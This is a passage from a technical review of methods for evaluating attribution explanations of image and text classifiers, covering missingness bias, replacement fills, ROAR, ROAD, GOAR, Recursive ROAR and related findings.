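| Generated fill | Plausible new content | It can restore or invent objects, and it is slow |

The last two fills depend on the rest of the image, so they can reconstruct what the tester meant to remove. Filling with the mean or with content from another image ignores the rest of the image, so the fill can contradict it.

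### Missingness bias

Blacking out parts of an image can push a classifier towards particular wrong classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out half of each ImageNet photograph in random patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the predictions of a ResNet-50 concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

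The network changed its predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most predictions had little to do with its content. Filling the patches with the dataset mean or random colours gave similar results. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias, but blur left enough information for Jain and colleagues to roughly make out the label of an entirely blurred image.

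Vision transformers can be tested without replacement values. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, converts each one into a token (a vector that includes the patch's position) and can process any number of tokens, so the tester can leave out the tokens of the removed patches. A small transformer tested this way usually kept its prediction or gave one that made sense for the remaining patches. It was also less biased than the ResNet when it received black patches, though leaving out tokens worked better.

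The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet and a transformer using LIME, an attribution method that switches random sets of patches off and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For each model, they then removed the patches scored highest by each of four explanations: the model's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four explanations. On the transformer, they changed fastest with the model's own explanation, and few changed with the random one.

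The ResNet result has two possible causes, because LIME also blacked out patches to calculate its scores. The test may have failed to detect good explanations, or the bias may have made the explanations poor before the test began. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different replacement colours, the highest-scored patches agreed from one colour to another barely more than random selections would, so the explanations were at least partly at fault.

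Not every convolutional network reacts this badly. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. The one trained on heavily altered images still predicted the correct class confidently when mean-coloured patches covered much of the picture. Jain and colleagues had altered their training images only by cropping and flipping. A tester therefore has to check how the particular model reacts to a replacement.

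### How the replacement changes the ranking

Blücher and colleagues check this by removing regions in random order and measuring the area under the curve of the original class's probability. They call this area the reference out-of-model-scope score, and it equals the random control in a deletion test. A high value means that the model still gives the original class a high probability after much of the image has been removed.

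A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, gave the highest scores. Patches from other training images looked natural individually but scored low because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. The choice of fill affected the score most, with an average interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. Simple fills kept the class recognisable for longer with large regions, while fills based on the surroundings worked better with small ones.

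To see how much this matters for rankings, Blücher and colleagues combined five fills, four region sizes and the two ResNet-50s into 40 versions of the pixel-flipping test. They ran each version on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods with most-relevant-first removal and 23 with least-relevant-first. Two of the fills were enough to move Integrated Gradients from first place to last among three methods:

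| Fill | Ranking, most-relevant-first | Ranking, least-relevant-first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from other training images | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient | Layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | Layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient |

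Someone promoting a new method could pick the version of the test in which it wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that choosing settings that look innocent can substantially change evaluation results, and recommends ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

Blücher and colleagues found that combining the two removal orders makes the ranking much steadier. Let $A_{\text{most}}$, $A_{\text{least}}$ and $A_{\text{random}}$ be the areas under the probability curves for the three orders. The improvements over random removal are

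$$A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}} .$$

All areas lie between 0 and 1, so the first improvement cannot exceed $A_{\text{random}}$ and the second cannot exceed $1 - A_{\text{random}}$. If random removal destroys the prediction almost at once, no method can do much better than random in most-relevant-first removal, so that order cannot separate good methods from bad ones. If the fill is so realistic that random removal does little harm, least-relevant-first removal has the same problem. Consistent with this, the measured spread between methods correlated with $A_{\text{random}}$ at 0.88 for most-relevant-first removal and −0.92 for least-relevant-first removal.

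Adding the two improvements gives the symmetric relevance gain,

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}},$$

the same difference between curves that some testers already used. The random control cancels out, and whichever order separates the methods better under a given fill has more influence on the result. The 40 versions then produced only 7 rankings, which differed just in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of the score for layer-wise relevance propagation fell to 0.0005, from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders.

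A ranking that stays the same across replacements may still be wrong. In the three-feature model, $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$, the two orders favour different rankings because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant, not because of the replacement, and taking the difference between the orders, as SRG does, hides this disagreement. The result does show that a ranking by SRG depends less on an arbitrary choice of replacement than a ranking by either order alone.

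### Whether to use the attribution method's own replacement value

Many attribution methods have their own replacement value. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, for example, explains how the output changes between black and the actual image. One can argue that a test of its scores should also use black, because a test with blur would measure a change the scores are not meant to describe. The argument against this is that a test using black favours methods built on black over those built on blur, even if both describe the model equally well.

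*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) gives a small example of how explanations can score better when they use the same reference images as the test. The public code for Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests uses a black image for deletion and a blurred one for insertion. Explanations calculated with the same pair got the best scores, although changing the references made little visible difference to the heatmaps.

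Blücher and colleagues measured how much Shapley values benefit from being calculated and tested with the same fill, using four fills for each step. The matching fill gave the best score, or came within 0.002 of it, in every comparison. A mismatch lowered SRG by up to 0.07. When the test filled regions by interpolation, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the mean, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35. They find it reassuring that Shapley values stayed ahead even with the worst mismatch.

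This is only partly reassuring, because the Shapley values and the test had more in common than the fill. The Shapley values were calculated by removing regions, and they applied to the same 25 regions that the test removed. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced a score for each pixel, and Blücher and colleagues then averaged these scores over each region.

The dispute is partly about what the test is for. To check whether Integrated Gradients with a black reference predicts the effect of blacking out pixels, the tester has to use black as the replacement value. To compare it with methods that have other references or none, the tester needs to test every method with each of several replacement values.

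### Mask leakage

Retraining adapts a network to the replacement value, but it also lets the network learn from the positions of the replaced pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network can then infer the class from the side the patch is on. ROAR scores the explanation poorly because accuracy stays high.

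Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together give about $C$ is the same whichever one we look at first:

$$I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M) = I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x').$$

The bar means "once we know". Rearranging gives

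$$\underbrace{I(x'; C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}} .$$

The evaluation outcome is the information about the class in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature information is what the filled image adds once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask alone gives about the class. The mitigator is what the mask adds once the filled image is known, so it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the image.

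In the left-or-right example, suppose that both sides are equally common, the mask covers the whole object, and the rest of the image gives no clue.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Evaluation outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Fill that hides the hole perfectly | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |

The explanation and the removed pixels are the same in both rows, so the fill alone changes the best possible accuracy from 100% to chance. Intermediate amounts of information limit the best possible accuracy to a range but don't determine its exact value. With two equally common classes and 0.5 bits of information about the class, that range is 75% to 89%.

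The formula defines feature information as zero when the mask already reveals the class, even if the remaining pixels would identify the class on their own. This happens, for example, when the mask covers only half of the object and the other half still shows which side it is on. Rong and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. When the mask and the remaining pixels both depend on the class, they must share some information, and no fill can separate them completely.

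Leakage keeps accuracy high, which makes an explanation look worse under most-relevant-first removal and better under keep-and-retrain. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless map that marks pixels for removal at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. After retraining, it would get the best possible score.

### How much class information the masks carry

To find out how much a mask reveals, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, so the network received the positions of the pixels an explanation had selected but not their colours. They made the masks from CIFAR-10 images using eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone or with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

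A small network trained to tell replaced pixels from original ones made almost no mistakes when the replacement was the mean. The masks were therefore visible in the filled images, and the mitigator was close to zero.

Together, the two results show that a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the mask, but not that it did so in any particular ROAR experiment. The accuracies are at least compatible with this having happened. Networks retrained on mean-filled images reached about 75% accuracy after the 10% to 50% of pixels rated most relevant by the same SmoothGrad version were removed.

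### ROAD

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (remove and debias), which hides the mask by filling each removed pixel from its neighbours. They call this fill noisy linear imputation.

1. Score the pixels with the attribution method and remove a chosen percentage, in either order.
2. For each removed pixel, write an equation that makes it the weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

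3. Insert the values of the pixels that are still there and solve all the equations together. Neighbouring removed pixels appear in each other's equations, so they cannot be solved one by one.
4. Add a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1), so that a network cannot recognise the fill by its exact linear pattern.
5. Run the original model on the filled images and record its accuracy, without retraining.
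6. Repeat for other percentages and attribution methods.

Suppose four columns of pixels get steadily brighter from left to right, with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the tester removes the middle row's pixels in the second and third columns, $a$ and $b$. Substituting the values of the known neighbours gives $a = 0.3 + b/6$ and $b = 0.533 + a/6$. The solution is $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, which are the original values. Before noise is added, the filled pixels therefore don't stand out, whereas filling them with the dataset mean would usually have left two visible dots.

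On CIFAR-10, the new fill made the two removal orders agree much more often. With the mean fill and retraining, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, it was best in both. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders over all eight methods. It also covers Food-101, which has larger images, and a fill generated by a GAN, a type of image-generating network.

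| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, original model | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

ROAD uses the noisy linear fill with the original model, and with that combination the two removal orders show no agreement on Food-101. Rong and colleagues note that the curves there lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. Mask leakage is also unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because the GAN hid the mask better than the linear fill did, but its two orders agreed less on CIFAR-10. Some disagreement may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding important ones.

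The case for skipping retraining is stronger. On CIFAR-10, the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for most-relevant-first removal and 0.94 for least-relevant-first with the noisy linear fill, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with the mean fill. On Food-101, both correlations were 0.81 with the noisy linear fill. Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR, hence the claim that ROAD saves up to 99% of the computation. The whole saving comes from not retraining, since a deletion test with the mean fill, which also skips retraining, took only 18 seconds.

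ROAD is popular for these practical reasons. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate explanations of traffic-sign classifiers because it needs no retraining and, they write, avoids distribution shift. In fact, ROAD reduces the shift but does not eliminate it. When Rong and colleagues removed the top half of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 46% with the noisy linear fill, and a retrained model's was 68%. With the mean fill the gap was wider, at 15% and 75%. Suwal and colleagues also use ROAD to compare networks trained in different ways, which is open to the objection that Edin and colleagues raised against comparing models by AOPC. ROAD is also sensitive to blurring of the attribution scores, which is discussed in the next section.

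### GOAR

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels, no matter what replaces them. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution method gives the pixels scores of $(1, 2, 0)$ and another gives them $(2, 1, 0)$. A retrained network can tell the images apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so its accuracy drops only when both are removed. ROAR therefore gives both methods the same result, although only the first method's scores are proportional to the differences.

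GOAR shifts the whole image $x$ in the direction opposite to the score vector $v$, giving $x - v$. The shifted image may carry a visible trace of $v$, from which a retrained network could learn the class. Park and colleagues therefore add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, which brings the image closer to natural ones. They then retrain a network and count the images it has misclassified at any shift strength so far. The count is cumulative because a large shift can move the two classes past each other and make them distinguishable again.

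In an artificial dataset with 64 features, where the gradient pointed in the correct direction, Park and colleagues mixed the gradient with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR could distinguish the noisy scores from the good ones, but ROAR and a version of ROAD with retraining could not. On handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, the two older tests rated every attribution method below random, while GOAR separated the methods and put the gradient and SmoothGrad first. Without the diffusion step, GOAR also rated every method below random, and the retrained networks had learned grid-like patterns.

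The gradient may have succeeded because the test favors it. A gradient is a direction in which to change the input, so subtracting it from an image makes sense. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give contributions to the output, and subtracting a contribution from a pixel's brightness has no obvious meaning. The artificial dataset was also designed so that the gradient was the right answer. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable for ranking them, which is what most users of a heatmap want. They add that the diffusion step is slow, taking three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, and may fail to remove broad, smooth traces of the scores.

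### When a generated fill restores what was removed

A good generative model may restore the object that was removed. If the tester removes a dog's ear, the model generates a new one based on the rest of the dog. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the ear appears unimportant even if the classifier had relied on it.

The ice-cream model, which uses the Celsius column and ignores the Fahrenheit one, shows the problem in tabular data. If a tester removes the Celsius value and fills it in from the rest of the row, the exact temperature can be recovered from the Fahrenheit value. The forecast does not change, so Celsius appears unimportant even though the model uses nothing else. Taking the Celsius value from another row would reveal the dependence, but it could produce a row with 30 °C and 41 °F, a combination absent from the training data.

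Blücher and colleagues show that if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, averaging them over all plausible fills would give the probability of the class given only the remaining pixels. A perfect fill of this kind would therefore measure the information left in the image, much as a retraining test does, rather than whether the original model used the removed pixels.

The objection also affects how to interpret a high reference out-of-model-scope score. Blücher and colleagues treat it as a sign that the altered images are reliable inputs, but the score would also be high if the fill kept restoring the object. Their best evidence against that explanation comes from a vision transformer, where filling patches by diffusion produced similar scores and internal activations to leaving out the patches' tokens, which cannot restore anything. However, they removed patches at random, so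 parts of the object usually remained either way. The comparison is weaker evidence about an attribution method that removes one complete feature and leaves everything around it.

Generated fills can also add content that was not in the original image. Rong and colleagues saw a GAN add new patterns to a dog's coat, and it produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Blücher and colleagues note that natural-looking content inevitably belongs to some class, which may not be the original one. They suggest averaging the classifier's output over several fills, which increases computation proportionally. Averaging would reduce the effect of an object that appears in one fill by chance, but not that of an ear that the generator adds every time.

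## Why retrained accuracy can rank attribution methods wrongly

ROAR ranks attribution methods by the accuracy of a new network trained without the features that each method scored highest, with lower accuracy counting as better. The previous section showed that mask leakage can keep this accuracy high even when the scores are good. Redundancy and negative scores can do the same, so a sound method may look worse than random. Conversely, a smooth map of scores can do well on ROAR even if it has nothing to do with the model.

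### Copies that the original model ignored

When features are redundant, a retrained model can replace a removed feature with another that carries the same information, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may recognise the review as positive from "great" alone, and a faithful method would give that word the highest score. But if the tester hides "great" and retrains, the new classifier can learn from "liked", and accuracy hardly changes.

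Hooker and colleagues knew of this problem and expected testers to recognize it from the shape of the curve. Accuracy would stay level while at least one copy of the information remained and drop sharply once the last copy was removed. But a bad ranking can produce the same shape, as the worst possible ranking did on their artificial data with 16 features. So a tester who sees a late drop can't tell whether the data are redundant or the scores are poor. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat a ROAR result that is no better than random as inconclusive.

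### Recursive ROAR

Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the scores after every round of retraining:

1. Train a model and use it to score every token of every text, in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each text, replace the highest-scored 10% of the tokens with a placeholder, which keeps the length of the text the same.
3. Train a new model on the altered texts and measure its performance on the altered test texts.
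4. Use the new model to score the tokens that are left, and replace another 10%. Tokens that are already hidden stay hidden.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing is left.
6. Do all of this with five random seeds, and again with tokens chosen at random.

In the ice-cream example, with one column removed per round, a faithful method ranks Celsius first. The retrained model has to use Fahrenheit, so the method now ranks Fahrenheit first, and the forecasts get worse as soon as that column is removed too. Plain ROAR would keep using the original scores, in which Fahrenheit has no weight and may come last.

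The text experiments suggest that the scores need recalculating for deep networks too. Hooker and colleagues had already suggested this for decision stumps, but thought it unnecessary for deep networks. Madsen and colleagues tested two networks on detecting diabetes from health records, and for both, gradient scores did better than random only under Recursive ROAR. These records average about 2,200 tokens and repeat a lot of information.

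Because the scores are recalculated, from the second round on they explain a different model from the original. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an attribution method on a type of model rather than on one trained model. The test can help someone choose a method for a project, but it cannot confirm that the explanations of a model already in use are faithful.

They checked the procedure on the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, using the weights of a linear model as scores. The Recursive ROAR curve was identical to the curve for the correct ranking, while plain ROAR did worse. However, the correct ranking here puts the four informative features first, although a linear model may also rely on the other 12. The check therefore confirms that Recursive ROAR finds the features that are informative in the data, which may differ from the features a model uses.

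The number of tokens removed per round also affects the result. If one round removes 50 tokens, they are all chosen from the same set of scores, so copies that the model did not use stay in the text until the next round. Only removing one token at a time would avoid this, but that takes too many training runs for long texts. Madsen and colleagues tried it for the first ten tokens. On the diabetes records, hiding ten tokens one at a time by Integrated Gradients lowered the performance of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to 55%, while hiding about 51 tokens in a single round lowered it only to 65%. They argue that their general conclusions hold for both step sizes, but individual scores depend on the step size.

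### Results on eight text datasets

Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve in one number, the relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after a fraction $r$ of the tokens has been hidden by the attribution method, and $b(r)$ the performance after hiding the same fraction at random. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

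The denominator is the largest possible area, which a method would reach if performance fell immediately to the level it has with every token hidden. Suppose performance averages 70% under random removal and 55% under the method, and is 40% with every token hidden. The RACU is then $(70-55)/(70-40) = 15/30$, or 50%. A method that does no better than random gets zero or less.

The experiments used two networks, RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. Attention weights are numbers the network calculates that set how much each word counts, and people often read them as an explanation. RoBERTa has many sets of these weights and there is no agreed way to combine them into one score per word, so Madsen and colleagues tested attention only on the LSTM. The datasets cover film reviews (IMDB and the shorter SST), health records, pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other (SNLI), and artificial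 stories with questions that can be answered from one, two or three sentences of the story (bAbI). The table gives the RACU in per cent.

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
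| Anaemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best on every dataset and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. It was better than the gradient on film reviews and worse on the artificial stories, although it took about 50 times as much computation. Attention did well on most datasets, which contradicts several earlier studies that rejected it as an explanation. Some scores are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Integrated Gradients on the three-sentence stories with RoBERTa runs from about −77 to −10.

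Most curves fell fastest over the first 10% or 20% of the tokens. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the most important tokens well but become noisy further down the ranking.

In a few cases, performance rose as more tokens were hidden. Hiding words cannot add information by itself, so the choice of which words to hide must have revealed something about the label. Madsen and colleagues had calculated the importance scores for the true label, so the choice depended on it. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester hides it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that a review containing "bad" is positive.

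### Negative scores

The same thing can happen with images, and Cai and colleagues think it is the main reason well-founded attribution methods do so badly on ROAR. When features are removed from the highest score down, the most strongly negative ones go last. These features count against the predicted class, but they are often highly relevant to the task, and a retrained network can learn from them.

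Cai and colleagues distinguish primary from secondary evidence. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two separate groups of features, $y$ a class and $y^*$ another class. Using mutual information, as in the analysis of mask leakage, they call $S_1$ primary and $S_2$ secondary evidence for $y$ if

$$I(S_1; y) > I(S_2; y) \gg 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(S_2; y^*) > I(S_2; y).$$

Secondary evidence carries some information about $y$ but more about $y^*$, so it may get a negative score when the network predicts $y$. Their first theorem states that removing the highest-scored features makes secondary evidence more informative about $y$ than it was before.

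In a hypothetical set of 1,000 digit images, 100 of each digit, a vertical stroke occurs in every 1, half of the 7s and no other digit. When an image could be either a 1 or a 7, the stroke is evidence for the 1, so it gets a high score in the 1s and a negative score in the 7s that contain it. Removing the highest-scored features therefore deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in those 7s.

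| | 1s with the stroke | 7s with the stroke | Chance that an image with the stroke is a 7 | Information about whether the image is a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100 | 50 | 33% | 0.06 bits |
| After removal | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0.19 bits |

In the original images, the stroke was weak evidence for a 7, but after pixels are removed, it appears only in 7s. The scores were right about the original network, but removing pixels according to them helped the retrained network recognise 7s.

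The proof covers a feature shared by two of several equally common classes, and it relies on a first-order approximation. Its conclusion can fail if the dataset has only two classes. Suppose a feature occurs in every example of one class and in a fifth of the other. Before removal, it carries 0.61 bits about the class, because any example without it must belong to the second class. After removal from the first class, it carries only 0.11 bits. This fits the text results, where Madsen and colleagues saw leakage on SNLI and the artificial stories, which have three or more classes, but not on the film reviews or health records, which have two. They also point out that most of the affected datasets are artificial, which is another possible explanation.

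### Worse than random again

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs), with a different network for each. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained on a tenth of the pixels. ROAR leaves the lowest-scored tenth, so lower accuracy is better. Keep-and-retrain, which Cai and colleagues call KEAR, leaves the highest-scored tenth, so higher accuracy is better.

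| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, no method beat random removal on any dataset, although the result for Integrated Gradients on STL-10 was too close to call. On MNIST, a model retrained on only the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored lowest reached 97% accuracy, compared with 99% on whole images. Pictures of the remaining pixels show why, with the negatively scored pixels of a 7 forming a 1 and those of a 9 forming a 4.

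ROAR and KEAR together are more informative than either alone. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model retrained on the highest-scored pixels should be more accurate than one retrained on the lowest-scored pixels, and that the opposite result points to attributions with the wrong signs. DiffROAR makes the same comparison. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three datasets, by 2, 4 and 11 percentage points, while the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST.

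That comparison puts the gradient at a disadvantage, however. A negative gradient means that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score, not that the pixel's current value counts against the class. Both ends of the signed gradient ranking are therefore important, and treating the lower end as unimportant misinterprets the scores.

### Ranking by magnitude

The most direct remedy is to remove the features with the largest absolute scores, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. In the digit example, this would remove the stroke from the 7s as well as the 1s, if its negative score was large enough.

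The best evidence for this remedy comes from the 2019 study. Squaring the scores, which is equivalent to ranking by magnitude, lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. For Guided Backprop, it improved the result by 8.4 percentage points with 90% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues concluded that magnitude may be a better indicator of importance than direction. The result also provides independent support for Cai and colleagues' explanation.

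They give little evidence for |ROAR| with full retraining. In an illustration based on Integrated Gradients, they report accuracy 6% lower than with random removal. In the same illustration, KEAR is more than 20% above ROAR, but the largest gap for Integrated Gradients in their full results is 11 points, so the 6% needs confirmation. Most of their results with magnitudes come from a test that needs less compute because it retrains only the last layer of the network, which the next section covers.

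|ROAR| also has two limits. It does nothing about redundancy, because a copy that the original network ignored has a score near zero and stays in the image. It also discards the sign, so a method that got every sign wrong would do just as well as one that got them all right.

### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues prefer KEAR, which avoids the problems with copies and negative features because it tests only whether the highest-scored features are useful. Their preference conflicts with the 2019 finding that keeping features distinguishes poorly between attribution methods. They argue that the ROAR results in that comparison were widely spread because it mixed methods that give signed scores with methods that don't. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so for them ROAR was already the same as |ROAR|.

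The 2019 figures support them. On Birdsnap, the spread across all methods is 60 percentage points under ROAR and 18 under keep-and-retrain. It shrinks to 17 and 13 among the signed methods alone, and to 11 and 8 among the unsigned ones. Most of ROAR's apparent advantage therefore came from the gap between signed and unsigned methods.

A wider spread would not make either test more valid, though, and Integrated Gradients winning under KEAR, as Cai and colleagues expected, remains weak support for KEAR. KEAR can also miss a serious fault. On Birdsnap, a network reached 64.6% accuracy with the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest and 65.0% with the tenth it scored lowest, so the ranking did not separate useful pixels from useless ones. The first result alone would look excellent, because it is close to the 66.7% for whole images.

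Keeping features also brings back leakage, this time in favour of the attribution method. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that, if the scores depend on the true class, the highest-scored features can predict the class better than the complete input does. This happens because the choice of features itself reveals the class. Scores that depend only on the input cannot have this effect, because processing the input cannot add information about the class.

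A tester can rule out this kind of leakage by explaining the class that the model predicts, because that class depends only on the input once the model is trained. Madsen and colleagues explained the true label instead because, when the model is wrong, the highest-scored tokens for its prediction are the misleading ones, and removing them would improve performance. The test result would then depend partly on how accurate the model was.

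*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* showed, by training a network on masks alone, that even scores for the predicted class can leak information about the class through the shape of the mask. The 99% on MNIST could be due to good scores or to the kept pixels tracing the outline of the predicted digit. Training a network only on the masks would help distinguish these explanations.

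### Blurring the scores

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than the squared basic methods. Negative scores cannot explain this gap, because none of these methods produces them. Song and colleagues found that smooth maps do better, and that smoothness predicts much of the difference between methods.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information. Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the map of scores, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. If $\tilde{A}$ is a blurred version of $A$, and the blurring uses nothing but the map itself, then

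$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Blurring the attribution map for a given image cannot add information about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR result, that improvement is therefore not evidence that the map is more informative about the model.

Song and colleagues prove this with a two-feature example. The features are independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and the label equals $x_1$. The attribution scores are $(2, 1)$ for a random half of the inputs and $(1, 2)$ for the rest. The tester removes the higher-scored feature by setting it to zero and retrains.

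- With scores of $(2, 1)$, the tester removes $x_1$. Only $x_2$ is left, and it says nothing about the label.
- With scores of $(1, 2)$, the tester removes $x_2$. The new model still sees $x_1$, which is the label.

The new model's input doesn't show which feature is missing. If there is a 1 in the first place, the label is certainly 1. If there is a 1 in the second place, both labels are equally likely. If both places are 0, which happens half of the time, the label is 0 in three cases out of four. The model's best possible accuracy is therefore 75%.

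If we replace both scores with their sum and then subtract a small amount, say 0.1, from the second, every input gets the scores $(3, 2.9)$, whatever the original scores were. These processed scores contain no information about the model. But the tester now always removes $x_1$, so accuracy falls to 50% and ROAR ranks the processed scores above the originals.

The example proves only that such a case exists. Its processing step was chosen to favour the informative feature, whereas an ordinary blur is applied without regard to where the information lies. Experiments are needed to show whether blurring helps in practice.

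### One random block

Song and colleagues first compared two random controls on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One removed randomly scattered pixels, and the other removed a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither used the model. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
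| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing a block covering 10% of the image lowered retrained accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels at random. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can largely compensate for scattered missing pixels, but a block removes a pixel along with its neighbours. ROAR therefore gives better scores to compact masks, for the same reason that it underrates methods when the data are redundant.

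This makes random pixels a weak control. Sarpong and Commey state the usual criterion for ROAR, that faithful scores should lower accuracy substantially more than random masking does. A single random rectangle easily meets it. In the 2019 study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad based on the plain gradient lowered accuracy to 12.4% and 9.2% on Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs, with 90% of the pixels removed. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5.3% for a random block on CUB-200, because the photographs and the training differed. The 2019 study did not test a random block, so it is unknown how well one would have done there.

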